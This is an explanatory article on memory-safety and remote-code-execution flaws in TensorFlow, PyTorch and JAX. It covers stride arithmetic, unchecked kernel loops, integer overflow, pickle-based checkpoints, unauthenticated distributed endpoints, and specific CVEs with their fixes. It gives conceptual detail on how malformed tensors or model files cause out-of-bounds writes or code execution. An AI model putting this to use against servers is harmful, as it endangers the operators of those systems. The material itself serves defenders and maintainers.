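# Memory-safety and remote-execution flaws in deep learning training frameworks

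## How a training framework works and whom it trusts

A deep learning framework is a software library for building and training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. The program feeds the network some examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A long run repeats this step many thousands of times. The best-known frameworks are TensorFlow and JAX, both from Google, and PyTorch, which began at Facebook (now Meta). Users of all three write fairly short Python programs, and the frameworks do the heavy arithmetic in native code, which is machine code compiled from languages such as C++.

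This native code is fast partly because it checks very little at run time. Its developers mostly assumed that the data, model files and network messages it handles would come from trusted sources. When that assumption fails, a malformed array can crash a training job or corrupt its memory, and a tampered model file or a message from an untrusted machine can let an attacker run commands. Researchers have published such flaws since at least 2017, when *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li et al., 2017) listed fifteen in three early frameworks and the libraries they depend on.

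### Tensors and addresses

Frameworks keep almost everything in tensors. A tensor is a multi-dimensional array made up of metadata, which records its shape, number type and layout, and a block of memory that contains the numbers. For example, a batch of three training examples with four measurements each is a 3 by 4 array. Stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each, it fills 48 bytes of memory, one row after another.

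To find an element, the framework uses the strides, which tell it how many elements to jump for each step along a dimension. In the example they are 4 and 1, because moving down a row skips four numbers and moving along a row skips one. The PyTorch developer Edward Yang, under his blog name ezyang (2019), in *PyTorch internals*, gives the rule: multiply each index by its stride and add up the results. With rows and columns counting from zero, that makes

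address = start of block + 4 bytes × (4 × row + 1 × column).

| Row, column | Elements from the start | Bytes from the start | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 9 | 36 | the right number |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 20 | the number at row 1, column 1 |
| 3, 0 | 12 | 48 | the first byte after the block |
| −1, 0 | −4 | −16 | memory in front of the block |

The formula gives an address for any pair of integers and does not use the length of the block, so some code has to check the indices against the shape first.

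Strides also let several tensors share one block. The first column of the example is a tensor of length 3 and stride 4 over the same 48 bytes. PyTorch creates it without copying any data, so a change to the column also changes the array. The storage records the length of the block, while the tensor records the shape, strides and starting offset, and the two records must agree. Not every operator checks that they do. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025), a guide for makers of new accelerator chips, includes an internal operator that creates a view "without safety checks".

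### From a Python call to native code

Suppose the training script multiplies the batch by a 4 by 2 matrix of weights with `torch.mm(x, w)`. C++ code generated by PyTorch's build system unpacks the Python arguments. The call then goes to the dispatcher, which selects the native function to run.

*How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains the selection by building a toy version of the dispatcher. The dispatcher holds a table that maps each pair of operator and dispatch key to a function. A dispatch key is a label such as CPU, CUDA (Nvidia's platform for computing on graphics processors, or GPUs) or Autograd (the part of PyTorch that computes gradients). Every tensor carries a set of these keys. The dispatcher adds any that the surrounding code has switched on, drops those it has already handled, and runs the function for the highest-ranking key that remains. For a GPU tensor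 in mixed-precision training, autocast runs first and converts the inputs to 16-bit numbers. Autograd then records what it will need later, and finally the kernel, a native function, does the multiplication.

A single call often runs several operators. When a user asks for a 3 by 3 array of random numbers, PyTorch's trace shows the operator `randn` calling one operator to allocate memory and another to fill it. An operator that lacks a kernel for some chip may break down into simpler operators or fall back to the CPU. A kernel can thus receive values that no user typed and no Python function checked.

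A kernel must first check that its input tensors have the right dimensions. "Error checking is really important!" ezyang writes. "Don't skimp on it!" The kernel then allocates memory for the result, picks the version of the code for the tensors' number type, and computes. The sample absolute-value kernel in PyTorch's guide shows why the checks matter. It confirms that it has two tensors, that they hold 32-bit floats, and that their sizes match. A loop then receives two bare memory addresses and a count, and writes that many results, but it has no information about the length of either block of memory. If a programmer deleted the size check, the kernel would still compile, and it would still give correct answers whenever the sizes matched.

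Matrix multiplication has the same weak point. Its loop runs along the four columns of the batch and down the four rows of the weight matrix together. If a kernel took its count from the batch alone and the weight matrix had only three rows, the kernel would read the eight bytes after the matrix as a fourth row of weights and include them in the sum. PyTorch tests for this case and raises an error, but it has over 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants, and the tests have to be right in all of them.

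Python would be safer for this work but far too slow, because its interpreter does extra bookkeeping for every element it touches. In C++, a kernel's author can use processor instructions that handle several numbers at once and can split the loop across processor cores. CUDA code, which is C++ with extensions for GPUs, runs the same function in thousands of threads. Both languages are memory-unsafe, meaning that by default nothing checks that an address falls inside the intended block of memory before the processor reads or writes there. PyTorch's tensor accessor, a helper for reading single elements, is typical. It checks the number of dimensions and the number type once, at the start, and does not check the accesses that follow.

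### Memory, gradients and checkpoints

The result of the multiplication needs its own 24 bytes. On a GPU, PyTorch takes them from a caching allocator, because returning memory to CUDA forces the CPU and GPU to wait for each other. According to *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator* (2022), the allocator rounds each request up to a multiple of 512 bytes and looks for the smallest free piece that fits. If it finds none for a small tensor (under 1 MB), it obtains 2 MB from CUDA and splits it. When the program no longer needs a tensor, the allocator keeps its piece to reuse for later tensors.

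Thousands of unrelated tensors can therefore sit side by side in one CUDA allocation. A kernel that overruns a 24-byte tensor first hits padding and then, past 512 bytes, another tensor's data. The hardware doesn't raise a fault because the whole 2 MB belongs to the process. The allocator also hides such mistakes from developers. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* warns that caching can interfere with memory-checking tools such as cuda-memcheck, and gives a setting that turns caching off.

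After the script computes the error, autograd goes through the recorded operations in reverse order and computes the gradients, which measure how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Every forward operation has a backward counterpart, such as `tanh_backward` for `tanh`, that takes a gradient as an extra input and needs its own tests.

Large models train on many machines. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, each worker process holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the data. The workers find one another at start-up through a shared address or store, a step called rendezvous. One worker sends its parameters to the rest so that all copies start out identical. After each backward pass, the workers average their gradients in an all-reduce, which is a form of collective communication, where all processes exchange data together. PyTorch's *Distributed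 Data Parallel* explains that the copies then stay identical because each optimizer, the code that updates the parameters, applies the same averages. Numbers from a rogue process would go into those averages too. Frameworks also offer remote procedure calls (RPC), which let one process run a function on another and get the result back.

The script periodically saves a checkpoint, a file containing the model's parameters and often the optimizer's state and some configuration. Checkpoints protect the run against a crash, and people usually share models as checkpoints. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes its format as a ZIP archive. The archive stores the blocks of numbers in separate files, and another file, `data.pkl`, describes how to assemble them into tensors and Python objects. That file uses pickle, Python's serialization format. Pickle's loader rebuilds objects by following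 instructions in the file, which can include calls to arbitrary functions.

### Memory faults

An out-of-bounds read takes data from outside the block of memory that the program allocated for the purpose. It may crash the process or silently carry someone else's data into the result. An out-of-bounds write is worse because it overwrites whatever is there, which may be another tensor or, in CPU memory, an address that the program will later jump to.

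Use after free means using a block of memory after the program has freed it. This is easy to do by accident on a GPU, because the allocator can hand out a freed block before the GPU has finished with its old contents. That is safe within one stream, a queue of GPU work that runs in order. But if a tensor from one stream is in use on another, the programmer has to tell the allocator, or the other stream may read a newer tensor's data.

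Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for its integer type and wraps around. In 32 bits, 65,536 × 65,536 gives 0, so a kernel that computed its output size that way would request no memory and then try to write four billion elements. A null dereference is an attempt to use address zero, the conventional marker for "no object", as when a kernel reads the first element of an empty tensor. The operating system normally stops the process. An assertion failure is a deliberate stop when an internal condition doesn't hold. TensorFlow's `CHECK` aborts the whole process, which protects the memory but ends the training job. PyTorch's `TORCH_CHECK` raises an error that a Python program can catch.

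### Trust boundaries and vulnerability records

Whether a fault matters for security depends on who can trigger it. In a household with an unlocked medicine cabinet, for example, the front door is the trust boundary, separating the adults who may open the cabinet from strangers who may not. The cabinet is reachable if someone on the wrong side of that door can get to it. The threat model is the household's view of who might do harm, what they can get at and what needs protecting. It probably includes burglars but may leave out a visiting three-year-old. When one comes to stay, the cabinet becomes a danger even though nothing about it has changed.

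A trust boundary is the line across which data or requests come from a party who is not trusted to run code. A researcher who feeds a malformed array to a kernel on her own laptop puts only her own machine at risk. If the same kernel runs behind a website that accepts strangers' files, a stranger could use such an array to attack the server.

The public record of vulnerabilities is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, including software companies and the code-hosting site GitHub, give each reported flaw a number. GitHub, for instance, assigned the number in OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a PyTorch entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. An entry is a report and can be wrong. The text of CVE-2025-2953, a crash in a PyTorch pooling function that Debian lists among its open issues, includes the remark that the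 vulnerability's "real existence" is "still doubted".

Many entries also carry a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score from 0 to 10. A formula computes it from ratings of whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something, and how badly secrecy, integrity and availability suffer. The organisation that issued the CVE number, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, or others may do the scoring, and they disagree. For example, CVE-2026-4538, a flaw in PyTorch's loader for one of its model formats, scores 5.3 in OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-4538* (2026) and 7.8 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026). Both entries use the same version of the formula and the same description. The entire gap comes from one scorer rating the harm low and the other rating it high.

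### Three kinds of flaw, and a principle

Three kinds of flaw follow from this design. In kernels, a missing check on a shape or an index lets a loop compute addresses outside its memory block, or lets a bad value reach an assertion that kills the process. On the network, the endpoints that serve rendezvous, collective communication and RPC take instructions from any machine that can connect to them. PyTorch's *Security Policy* states that, for performance reasons, these features have no authorization protocol or encryption, and that they are for internal communication only. In file loading, attackers can sometimes get code past a safe-loading mode, such as PyTorch's `weights_only`, that is meant to accept parameters and refuse code. CVE-2025-32434 is one such flaw, which PyTorch's developers fixed in version 2.6.0.

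The two main frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, decide which of these flaws to accept as their responsibility on the principle that models are programs. TensorFlow's developers explain in *Using TensorFlow Securely* that "TensorFlow models are programs". A TensorFlow model is a graph of operations that the framework executes, and the available operations are powerful enough that a user who loads an unknown graph should assume it can do anything the process can do. The developers therefore consider using an untrusted model equivalent to running untrusted code. The PyTorch developers write "Pytorch models are programs" and draw the same equivalence. Both teams advise people who must run an unknown model to do it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system.

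This principle affects which bugs developers treat as vulnerabilities. TensorFlow's developers treat memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only if an attacker can reach and exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. The policy shipped with PyTorch 2.6.0 lists untrusted models, untrusted inputs and distributed features among the topics that PyTorch's developers do not consider vulnerabilities.

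## Missing shape and index checks in TensorFlow and PyTorch kernels

Kernel authors are responsible for checking that input tensors are compatible, and they have often left a check out. TensorFlow has published several hundred security advisories, many with titles such as "Heap OOB in SparseBinCount". The heap is the part of memory from which a program requests blocks while it runs, and OOB means out of bounds.

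### How a loop leaves its block of memory

A hypothetical kernel adds up sales by shop. It takes the number of shops, a list of shop numbers and a list of amounts, and each list has one entry per sale.

1. The kernel reads the number of shops, say 10, and requests a block for ten totals. Each total is a 32-bit float, so the block is 40 bytes long.
2. It takes the number of sales from the length of the list of shop numbers.
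3. For each sale it reads the shop number and the amount, multiplies the shop number by four to find that shop's total in the block, and adds the amount to it.

The code is correct only if the list of amounts is as long as the list of shop numbers and every shop number is from 0 to 9, but it checks neither condition. Ordinary data meets both, so the kernel passes ordinary tests.

If a caller passes three shop numbers and one amount, the kernel reads the eight bytes after the amount on its second and third iterations and adds them to the shops' totals. If the lists are the same length but one sale has shop number 1,000, the kernel writes to an address 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 bytes past the start of the block. The block is 40 bytes long, so the write lands 3,960 bytes past its end.

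Operating systems protect memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and stop a process only when it accesses a page that isn't mapped to it. A write 3,960 bytes past the end will often land on a page that is mapped, where it changes four bytes of another object while the program keeps running. An index of a billion is more likely to cause a crash, so the smaller error can be worse. What an attacker gains depends on what those four bytes stored.

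The two missing tests differ in cost. Comparing the lengths of the lists takes one comparison per call. Checking the shop numbers takes at least one for every sale, and on a GPU, where thousands of threads run the loop at once, no single thread can simply raise a Python error. (JAX clamps many bad indices into range instead.)

Integer overflow can defeat even a complete set of index checks. A 32-bit element count keeps only the remainder after division by 2³², so the count for a 65,536 by 65,536 output, which has exactly 2³² elements, wraps to 0.

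| Shape of the output | Elements the loop writes | The same count in 32 bits | Bytes requested, at 4 per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 65,536 × 65,536 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 | 0 |
| 65,537 × 65,536 | 4,295,032,832 | 65,536 | 262,144 |

With the 65,536 by 65,536 shape, the first write is out of bounds. One more row makes the fault harder to notice, because the kernel then gets a block that holds exactly one row. It fills that row correctly, then writes 65,536 more rows past the end of the block. The row and column counters stay too small to wrap, so the loop doesn't end early. Index checks also pass, because a position such as row 5, column 7 is valid in the declared shape even though the block is too small to contain it.

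A 64-bit element count overflows for a shape of 2³² by 2³². Some operators accept a shape as a list of numbers, so a caller can specify any dimensions without having a tensor that large.

### The families that recur

A good share of the advisories involve sparse tensors, which save memory by storing only nonzero elements. TensorFlow represents a sparse tensor as three ordinary tensors: `indices` for the position of each stored element, `values` for the elements themselves, and `dense_shape` for the size of the full array. For a 1,000 by 1,000 array with three nonzero elements, `indices` is 3 by 2, `values` has length 3, and `dense_shape` has length 2. A caller can pass any three tensors, so every sparse kernel has to check that they are consistent with each other.

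`SparseFillEmptyRows` inserts a default value into each row that has no elements. According to OSV's *`SparseFillEmptyRows` heap OOB*, the kernel accessed memory out of bounds whenever the size of `indices` did not match the size of `values`. The developers fixed this in TensorFlow 2.7.0 and copied the fix to 2.6.1, 2.5.2 and 2.4.4. In 2.5.0 they had already fixed a null dereference in the same kernel that occurred when `dense_shape` was empty. According to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2021-29565 Detail*, the missing check there "was covered under a `TODO`", a programmer's note about work left for later.

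TensorFlow's `SparseBinCount` counts how often each number occurs in each row of a sparse tensor. For each element, the kernel takes the row from `indices` and the column from `values`, then writes to the output at that position without checking either against the output's size. A value that is too large therefore causes a write past the end of the output, and a negative value causes a write before its start. Corgea, a security company, includes the loop in its copy of the advisory, *Heap OOB in `SparseBinCount`*. Checking shapes alone can't catch the fault, because the column numbers come from the data being counted. NVD's *CVE-2021-41226 Detail* attributes the flaw to missing validation between the elements of `values` and the shape of the output. TensorFlow 2.7.0 includes the fix.

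Ragged tensors hold rows of unequal length. TensorFlow keeps all the elements in one list, and a second list of splits marks where each row begins and ends. Splits of 0, 3, 3 and 7 mean that the first row has elements 0 to 2, the second is empty and the third has elements 3 to 6. Kernels use the splits as loop limits, so a split beyond the end of the element list makes the loop run past it. TensorFlow's 2020 advisories include a heap buffer overflow of this kind in `RaggedCountSparseOutput`.

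`SparseAdd` adds two sparse tensors, each passed as three ordinary ones. The kernel already had many checks on these inputs, but CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29609 (GCVE-0-2021-29609)*, an entry in the database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists two that were missing. The kernel didn't test whether the tensors were empty, or whether each row of `indices` had as many numbers as the sparse tensor had dimensions. Either omission let a caller pass three tensors that didn't describe a valid sparse tensor, which could cause a null dereference or a write outside the heap block.

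Gradient kernels have an additional problem because they need the size of a tensor that they don't receive. Average pooling, for example, replaces each small window of an image or volume with its average. With non-overlapping windows of two elements, inputs of length four and five both give two averages, because the fifth element is left over. The backward kernel can't recover the input's length from the gradient, so it needs the length as an argument. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.AvgPool3DGrad* takes the input's shape as a tensor, `orig_input_shape`, alongside the gradient, `grad`.

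During training, the framework fills in both arguments, the shape and the gradient, from the same forward call, so they agree. A direct call to the operator can pass any pair. The programmer assumed that the first and last dimensions, the number of examples and the number of channels, would match, and NVD's *CVE-2021-29577 Detail* attributes the resulting heap overflow to the lack of a check. If the shape gives two examples and the gradient has eight, a loop that follows the gradient goes six examples beyond the end of the output. If the numbers are reversed, a loop that follows the output reads six examples beyond the end of the gradient. Either loop is unsafe for some mismatch, so the kernel has to compare the two arguments. TensorFlow's developers added the fix in 2.5.0. The advisory list also includes heap faults in another pooling gradient, `FractionalAvgPoolGrad`, which they fixed in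 2.5.0, 2.6.0 and 2.8.0.

Quantized kernels represent real numbers as small integers, usually of 8 bits. Each tensor comes with the minimum and maximum of the range that its integers cover. If the range is −1 to 1, 0 stands for −1 and 255 stands for 1. `QuantizedMul` multiplies two such tensors, so it takes four extra arguments, each meant to be a scalar, a tensor with exactly one number. The kernel read the first element of each without checking that it existed. If a caller passed an empty tensor, the kernel read whatever lay at the address where the first element should have been. NVD's *CVE-2021-29535 Detail* describes the result as a heap buffer overflow caused by invalid thresholds. The patch adds a check that each range argument is a scalar, according to the security company Miggo, whose analysis is machine-written but fits the advisory.

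Most element-wise operations, such as adding two tensors number by number, support broadcasting, which stretches a dimension of size 1 to match the other tensor. The broadcasting code has to compare the two shapes. Some operations, including the gradients of element-wise functions, don't need broadcasting and skipped that code. NVD's *CVE-2021-37659 Detail* reports that their shared code assumed both inputs had the same number of elements and never checked. If one tensor had 100 numbers and the other had 10, the loop could read 90 elements past the end of the smaller one. The flaw affected every binary element-wise operation that skips broadcasting, and TensorFlow 2.6.0 fixes it.

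Zero-sized dimensions cause faults even when all the shapes agree. Empty tensors can be legitimate values, since a script that keeps only the rows of a batch that pass some test may end up with a 0 by 4 array. But a convolution, which slides a small array of weights called a filter across an image, can't do anything sensible with an empty filter, and TensorFlow's convolution kernels divided by zero when they received one. NVD's *CVE-2021-41209 Detail* dates the fix to 2.7.0. In the related gradient kernel `Conv2DBackpropFilter`, the divisor was `work_unit_size`, which the code computed from the shapes of its arguments. NVD's *CVE-2021-29538 Detail* explains that this value is 0 if all the shapes are empty, and that the kernel didn't check for 0 before dividing. On an ordinary server processor, dividing an integer by zero normally ends the process, so the training job stops but memory isn't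 corrupted. The developers fixed divisions by zero in convolution kernels in 2.5.0, 2.6.0, 2.7.0 and 2.8.0.

Deep learning frameworks number axes, the dimensions along which an operator works, the way Python numbers list items, so −1 means the last one. A kernel converts a negative axis by adding the number of dimensions. For a four-dimensional tensor, −1 becomes 3, but −7 becomes −3, and a kernel that then looks up the length of dimension −3 reads memory before the start of its list of lengths. In TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and small devices, a function named `ResolveAxis` did the conversion. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-15207*, the function checked the converted value only in debug builds. TensorFlow's developers fixed the flaw in 2.3.1 and in four older release lines.

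### Where a check can be, and why it may be missing

A framework can check arguments in the Python function that the user calls, in a step called shape inference, and in the kernel.

Checks in Python give the clearest error messages, but they cover only callers who use the Python function that contains them. TensorFlow's `tf.raw_ops` module lets a program call operators almost directly, and many of the published test cases use it. Operators also call one another from C++, and a server may execute a saved graph without running the Python function that built it. An engineer at Red Hat, which ships PyTorch with its AI products, listed the protections around one PyTorch sparse kernel and noted that Python-level validation "prevents most attack vectors". If a caller gets past that layer, only the kernel's own checks remain.

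Shape inference calculates the shape of an operator's output from the shapes of its inputs before any arithmetic starts. For most operators, TensorFlow has a C++ shape inference function that can reject incompatible inputs while a graph is being built. This function is a natural place for a check because the developer already has to write down there how the shapes relate. But in eager mode, the default since TensorFlow 2, TensorFlow runs each operator as soon as Python reaches it and skips the shape inference function. If a check is in that function but not in the kernel, the operator runs without it in eager mode.

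TensorFlow's developers argue in their security policy that the effect of missing checks on security "should be low", since an attacker would need to control the model, which they already count as running code. They also advise against serving models in eager mode. Their argument holds when the attacker chooses the operators and writes the arguments, but it is weaker when a shape depends on the data. An outsider who supplies only a file may still determine how many elements a tensor has, or whether it is empty, and then the missing check would have protected a trusted model from malicious data.

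Eager mode also allowed programs to pass invalid resource handles to several TensorFlow operators, which had been impossible in graph mode, according to the copy of the CVE text at Checkmarx, a software security company. A resource handle is a reference to an object, such as a variable or a table, that TensorFlow keeps between steps. Passing an empty handle led to a null pointer inside TensorFlow. The developers fixed this in versions 2.6.4, 2.7.2, 2.8.1 and 2.9.0.

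Where shape inference does run, it works mainly from shapes. It can reject three indices with one value, but it can't detect that a number in `SparseBinCount`'s `values` is too large, and some shapes may still be unknown while TensorFlow builds a graph. The inference functions, which should catch bad shapes, are also C++ code and have had memory bugs themselves. The advisory list includes out-of-bounds reads during shape inference for `ReverseSequence` and `QuantizeV2`.

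The kernel is the last place to check shapes and indices before the loop runs. It has the actual tensors, and every caller goes through it, so a check there protects all callers. An author may have postponed the check, as in `SparseFillEmptyRows`, or missed one condition, as in `SparseAdd`. A check may also be in the source code but not in the release. TensorFlow's `DCHECK`, for example, is an assertion that the compiler keeps in the debug build for developers and drops from the faster release build for users.

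`RaggedTensorToTensor`, which converts a ragged tensor to an ordinary one, had several of these assertions against out-of-bounds access. They did nothing in release builds, so they "don't prevent anything", according to the entry in GCVE, another public vulnerability database. The only check that ran in release builds was that one particular tensor was not empty, and the kernel did not check the others. Debug-only checks also mislead people who work on the code. A reviewer who sees a `DCHECK` above a loop can easily assume the access is safe, and a developer who tries bad input on a debug build sees the assertion fail cleanly instead of the memory fault that users get in the release build.

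### Sparse indices that change after the check

An input can also pass a check and later become invalid. Red Hat's reports on the PyTorch kernel `SpmmReduceKernel` concern this possibility. The kernel multiplies a sparse matrix by a dense one, which stores every element. The sparse matrix is in compressed sparse row format, which lists the nonzero elements row by row with a column number for each. For an element in column c, the kernel fetches row c of the dense matrix. If the dense matrix has five rows of three 32-bit floats, it fills 60 bytes and row c begins at byte 12 × c. Column numbers 0 to 4 are valid, but a column number of 40 would send the kernel to byte 480, past the end of the matrix.

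Before the loop, PyTorch compares the declared number of columns in the sparse matrix with the declared number of rows in the dense one, but it doesn't check the column numbers themselves. The multiplication is safe only if those numbers were checked earlier and haven't changed since. Red Hat's *[Security] CONFIRMED Post-Creation Index Modification Vulnerability in SpmmReduceKernel.cpp* points out that PyTorch's `col_indices()` method returns the matrix's own list of column numbers, not a copy, so a program can create a valid sparse matrix, change a number in that list and then multiply. The ticket also alleges that, when a matrix is created, PyTorch accepts a column number equal to the number of columns, which is one more than the highest valid number.

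The ticket rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 8.5, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. The test script prints its "confirmed" message whenever the multiplication returns without an error. This shows that no check stopped the call, which is the main part of the claim, but the script doesn't examine what memory the kernel read. The ticket also claims that an attacker could write to arbitrary addresses, but in the code it quotes, the column number determines only where the kernel reads, and the output row determines where it writes. This evidence makes an out-of-bounds read plausible, but an out-of-bounds write would need a further step.

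A bot-written ticket about the same lines, Red Hat's *[BOT][Security] Multiple NULL Pointer Dereference Vulnerabilities in SpmmReduceKernel.cpp:60-62*, rates the problem less severely, as a latent flaw of low to medium severity. PyTorch's existing protections stopped all 11 of its test scenarios. Those scenarios, such as empty matrices and memory shortages, were attempts to produce null pointers, so they don't settle the question of changed indices. Neither ticket names anyone responsible for a repair, though the bot's ticket links to a proposed fix in Red Hat's own copy of PyTorch.

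Anyone who can call `col_indices()` from Python can already run code, so this route matters little by itself. Bad column numbers are more serious when they come from outside, and if nothing checks them, an attacker doesn't need to change them after a check. vLLM, a program for serving language models, lets users send a prompt as a tensor instead of text. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off its integrity checks for sparse tensors by default, and a malformed sparse tensor could then cause an out-of-bounds write when vLLM converted it to a dense one. vLLM 0.11.1 included a patch, but in June 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* reported that it had only disabled the feature by default and left the cause in place. Users who turned the feature on still had no validation of sparse tensors until version 0.13.0, and PyTorch's checks were still off by default.

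### How developers repair the faults

Most fixes add a few lines at the top of the kernel that compare the arguments and return an error if they don't match, which the user sees as a Python exception. How a check fails also matters. Many entries on TensorFlow's list have "CHECK fail" in their titles, meaning that the code detected the bad value but then aborted the whole process. The usual fix for these is to return an error instead.

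Developers also have to decide where to check sparse indices. Red Hat's *[Security] PyTorch Sparse CSR Tensor Security Vulnerability Demonstration* recommends that `col_indices()` return a copy or a read-only view, and that the kernel compare each column number with the number of rows in the dense matrix. The copy would protect only against changes made through that method. The kernel comparison would also cover tensors from files or network requests, and programs that have the integrity checks turned off. It adds one comparison per stored element, which matters less as the dense matrix gets wider, because the kernel already does one multiplication per column of that matrix for each stored element.

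Overflow needs a different repair because a count that has wrapped looks like any other number. The code has to check the dimensions before multiplying them, and one simple way is to use division. The largest unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,295. Dividing it by a first dimension of 65,536 and rounding down gives 65,535, so the code can reject any second dimension above that.

TensorFlow has shared functions for shape arithmetic, so kernel authors don't have to write overflow checks themselves, but older code for constructing shapes aborted the process when it detected an overflow. `AddManySparseToTensorsMap`, an operator that stores a batch of sparse tensors for later use, took its output dimensions directly from its `sparse_shape` argument and passed them to this older code. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29523 (GCVE-0-2021-29523)* (2021) names two functions that kernels should use instead, `BuildTensorShapeBase`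 and `AddDimWithStatus`. These return an error when the dimensions overflow, and the kernel can pass that error on. TensorFlow 2.5.0 included the fix.

Variant analysis means taking one confirmed fault and searching the rest of the code for the same mistake. After the 2020 report of bad splits in `RaggedCountSparseOutput`, TensorFlow's developers published five more advisories for that kernel and closely related ones, and attributed each to variant analysis. A search can also start without a security report. In 2021, developers trying to make GPU operators give identical results on every run used internal tools and found that several operators lacked shape checks. Ecosyste.ms' *Incomplete validation of shapes in multiple TF ops* covers all of these in one advisory with several patches, for which the developers had no test cases. Many other reports came from fuzzing, in which a program repeatedly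 calls operators with generated arguments and records the crashes.

These searches don't always find every flaw. The `QuantizeAndDequantize` operators convert numbers to a quantized range and back, so that a network can adapt to the loss of precision during training. TensorFlow's list has nine advisories for them between 2020 and 2023. One covers an out-of-bounds read in every numbered version of the operator, which the developers fixed in 2.7.0. Later advisories cover a heap overflow in `QuantizeAndDequantizeV2` that affected releases up to 2.11.0, and then another out-of-bounds read in `QuantizeAndDequantize` that affected releases up to 2.12.0. The kernel of an operator with several arguments must check many conditions, and a patch for one doesn't fix the others.

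## How JAX and XLA handle bad shapes and indices

TensorFlow and PyTorch ship most kernels precompiled, so each kernel has to accept tensors of any shape. JAX usually turns the user's Python function into a program for one set of shapes. XLA (Accelerated Linear Algebra), a compiler that Google first built for TensorFlow, then generates native code from that program. XLA therefore has the size of nearly every array before any arithmetic starts, but not the values inside, some of which are indices.

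### Checking shapes before the program runs

When a program first calls a function marked with `jax.jit`, JAX runs the Python code with stand-ins for the arguments, called tracers, which have a shape and a number type but no values. JAX records every operation on the tracers, and XLA compiles the record. Later calls with the same shapes and types skip the Python code and run the compiled version. *The Sharp Bits*, JAX's guide to the framework's pitfalls, demonstrates that JAX runs the Python function again if a shape changes. A service that passes requests of any length straight to a compiled function therefore triggers a new compilation for each new length.

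JAX checks shapes while it traces. For a matrix multiplication, XLA's *Operation semantics* requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. Multiplying a 3 by 4 batch by a weight matrix with three rows therefore raises a Python error before XLA compiles a loop that could read a nonexistent fourth row. A function that adds up sales by shop fails in the same way if it gets three shop numbers and two amounts. With three shop numbers and one amount it runs, because JAX, like NumPy, broadcasts the amount to all three sales. This may not be what the programmer intended, but the loop stays inside its memory.

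XLA also takes each buffer's size and each loop's bounds from the same shape. In a handwritten kernel, the size and bounds can come from different arguments, as in TensorFlow's `AvgPool3DGrad`, where a caller could pass an input shape that didn't match the gradient. When JAX computes a gradient, it already has the input's shape from tracing, so the user doesn't supply it.

No array's shape inside a compiled JAX function may depend on an array's values. JAX's guide gives the example of a function that sums an array but skips any NaN ("not a number", the marker for an invalid result). One method copies the valid elements into a shorter array and adds them up. For 1, 2, NaN, 3, 4 the shorter array has four elements, but JAX can't determine that while tracing, so it raises an error. A version that compiles replaces the NaN with zero and adds all five numbers, which also gives 10. An outsider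 who controls only the values in a compiled function's input therefore can't change the size of any array.

The same rule applies to a slice's size but not its starting position. The starting position, like a shop number or any other index, may come from the data, so checks during tracing can't catch a bad one.

### Reading index 12 of a 10-element array

NumPy raises an error if a program reads index 12 of an array with ten elements. JAX doesn't, because, according to its developers, raising an error from code on an accelerator, such as a GPU, "can be difficult or impossible". Instead, JAX clamps an out-of-bounds index to the nearest valid position when reading and skips the update when writing.

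Suppose a program reads index 12 of an array that holds the ten values 0.0 to 9.0 as 32-bit floats. The array takes up 40 bytes, so an unchecked C++ loop would read four bytes starting at byte 48, eight bytes past the end. JAX changes the index to 9 and returns the last element, 9.0. If the program instead adds 5 at index 12, all ten elements keep their values. Programmers can choose other behaviour with the `mode` setting, which JAX's documentation covers under indexed updates.

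| Mode | Reading index 12 | Adding 5 at index 12 |
|---|---|---|
| `promise_in_bounds` (default) | 9.0 | no change |
| `clip` | 9.0 | the last element becomes 14.0 |
| `drop` or `fill` | NaN | no change |

In the default mode, JAX adds no checks and relies on the programmer to supply valid indices. Out-of-bounds indices are clamped or skipped "in practice", but this isn't guaranteed. For gather, which reads many indexed elements at once, JAX describes the result of an out-of-bounds index as implementation-defined, so it can vary with the hardware. According to AWS Neuron, out-of-bounds gathers and scatters (indexed writes) "can result in runtime errors" on Amazon's own AI chips.

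The programmer's choice of mode may not reach the hardware's compiler in a usable form either. JAX passes programs to compilers in a format called StableHLO. In *Adding 'mode' as an input-operand to scatter/gather Op*, Ratnalikar (2024) pointed out that StableHLO's scatter operation had no field for the mode. JAX put the mode in the location metadata, which links an operation to a line of source code.

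The results have also changed over time and differ between functions. In a GitHub thread that appears in Lightrun's *jax.numpy array indexing has different out of bounds behavior to numpy*, a user reported in 2019 that reading index 13 of a ten-element array returned 3, because the index wrapped around. Today the same read returns 9. The function `jnp.take`, which fetches elements by index, returns an invalid value such as NaN by default for an out-of-bounds index, according to JAX's *Change log*.

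Slices whose starting position comes from the data follow another rule. XLA moves the start of the slice until the whole slice fits:

new start = min(max(start, 0), length − size).

If a program reads three elements starting at index 9 of a ten-element array, XLA moves the start to min(9, 10 − 3) = 7 and returns elements 7, 8 and 9. A write of three elements at index 9 also moves to 7. XLA doesn't skip the write, so it overwrites elements 7 and 8, which are outside the requested range. A program that keeps adding single records to a full buffer in this way replaces the last record every time.

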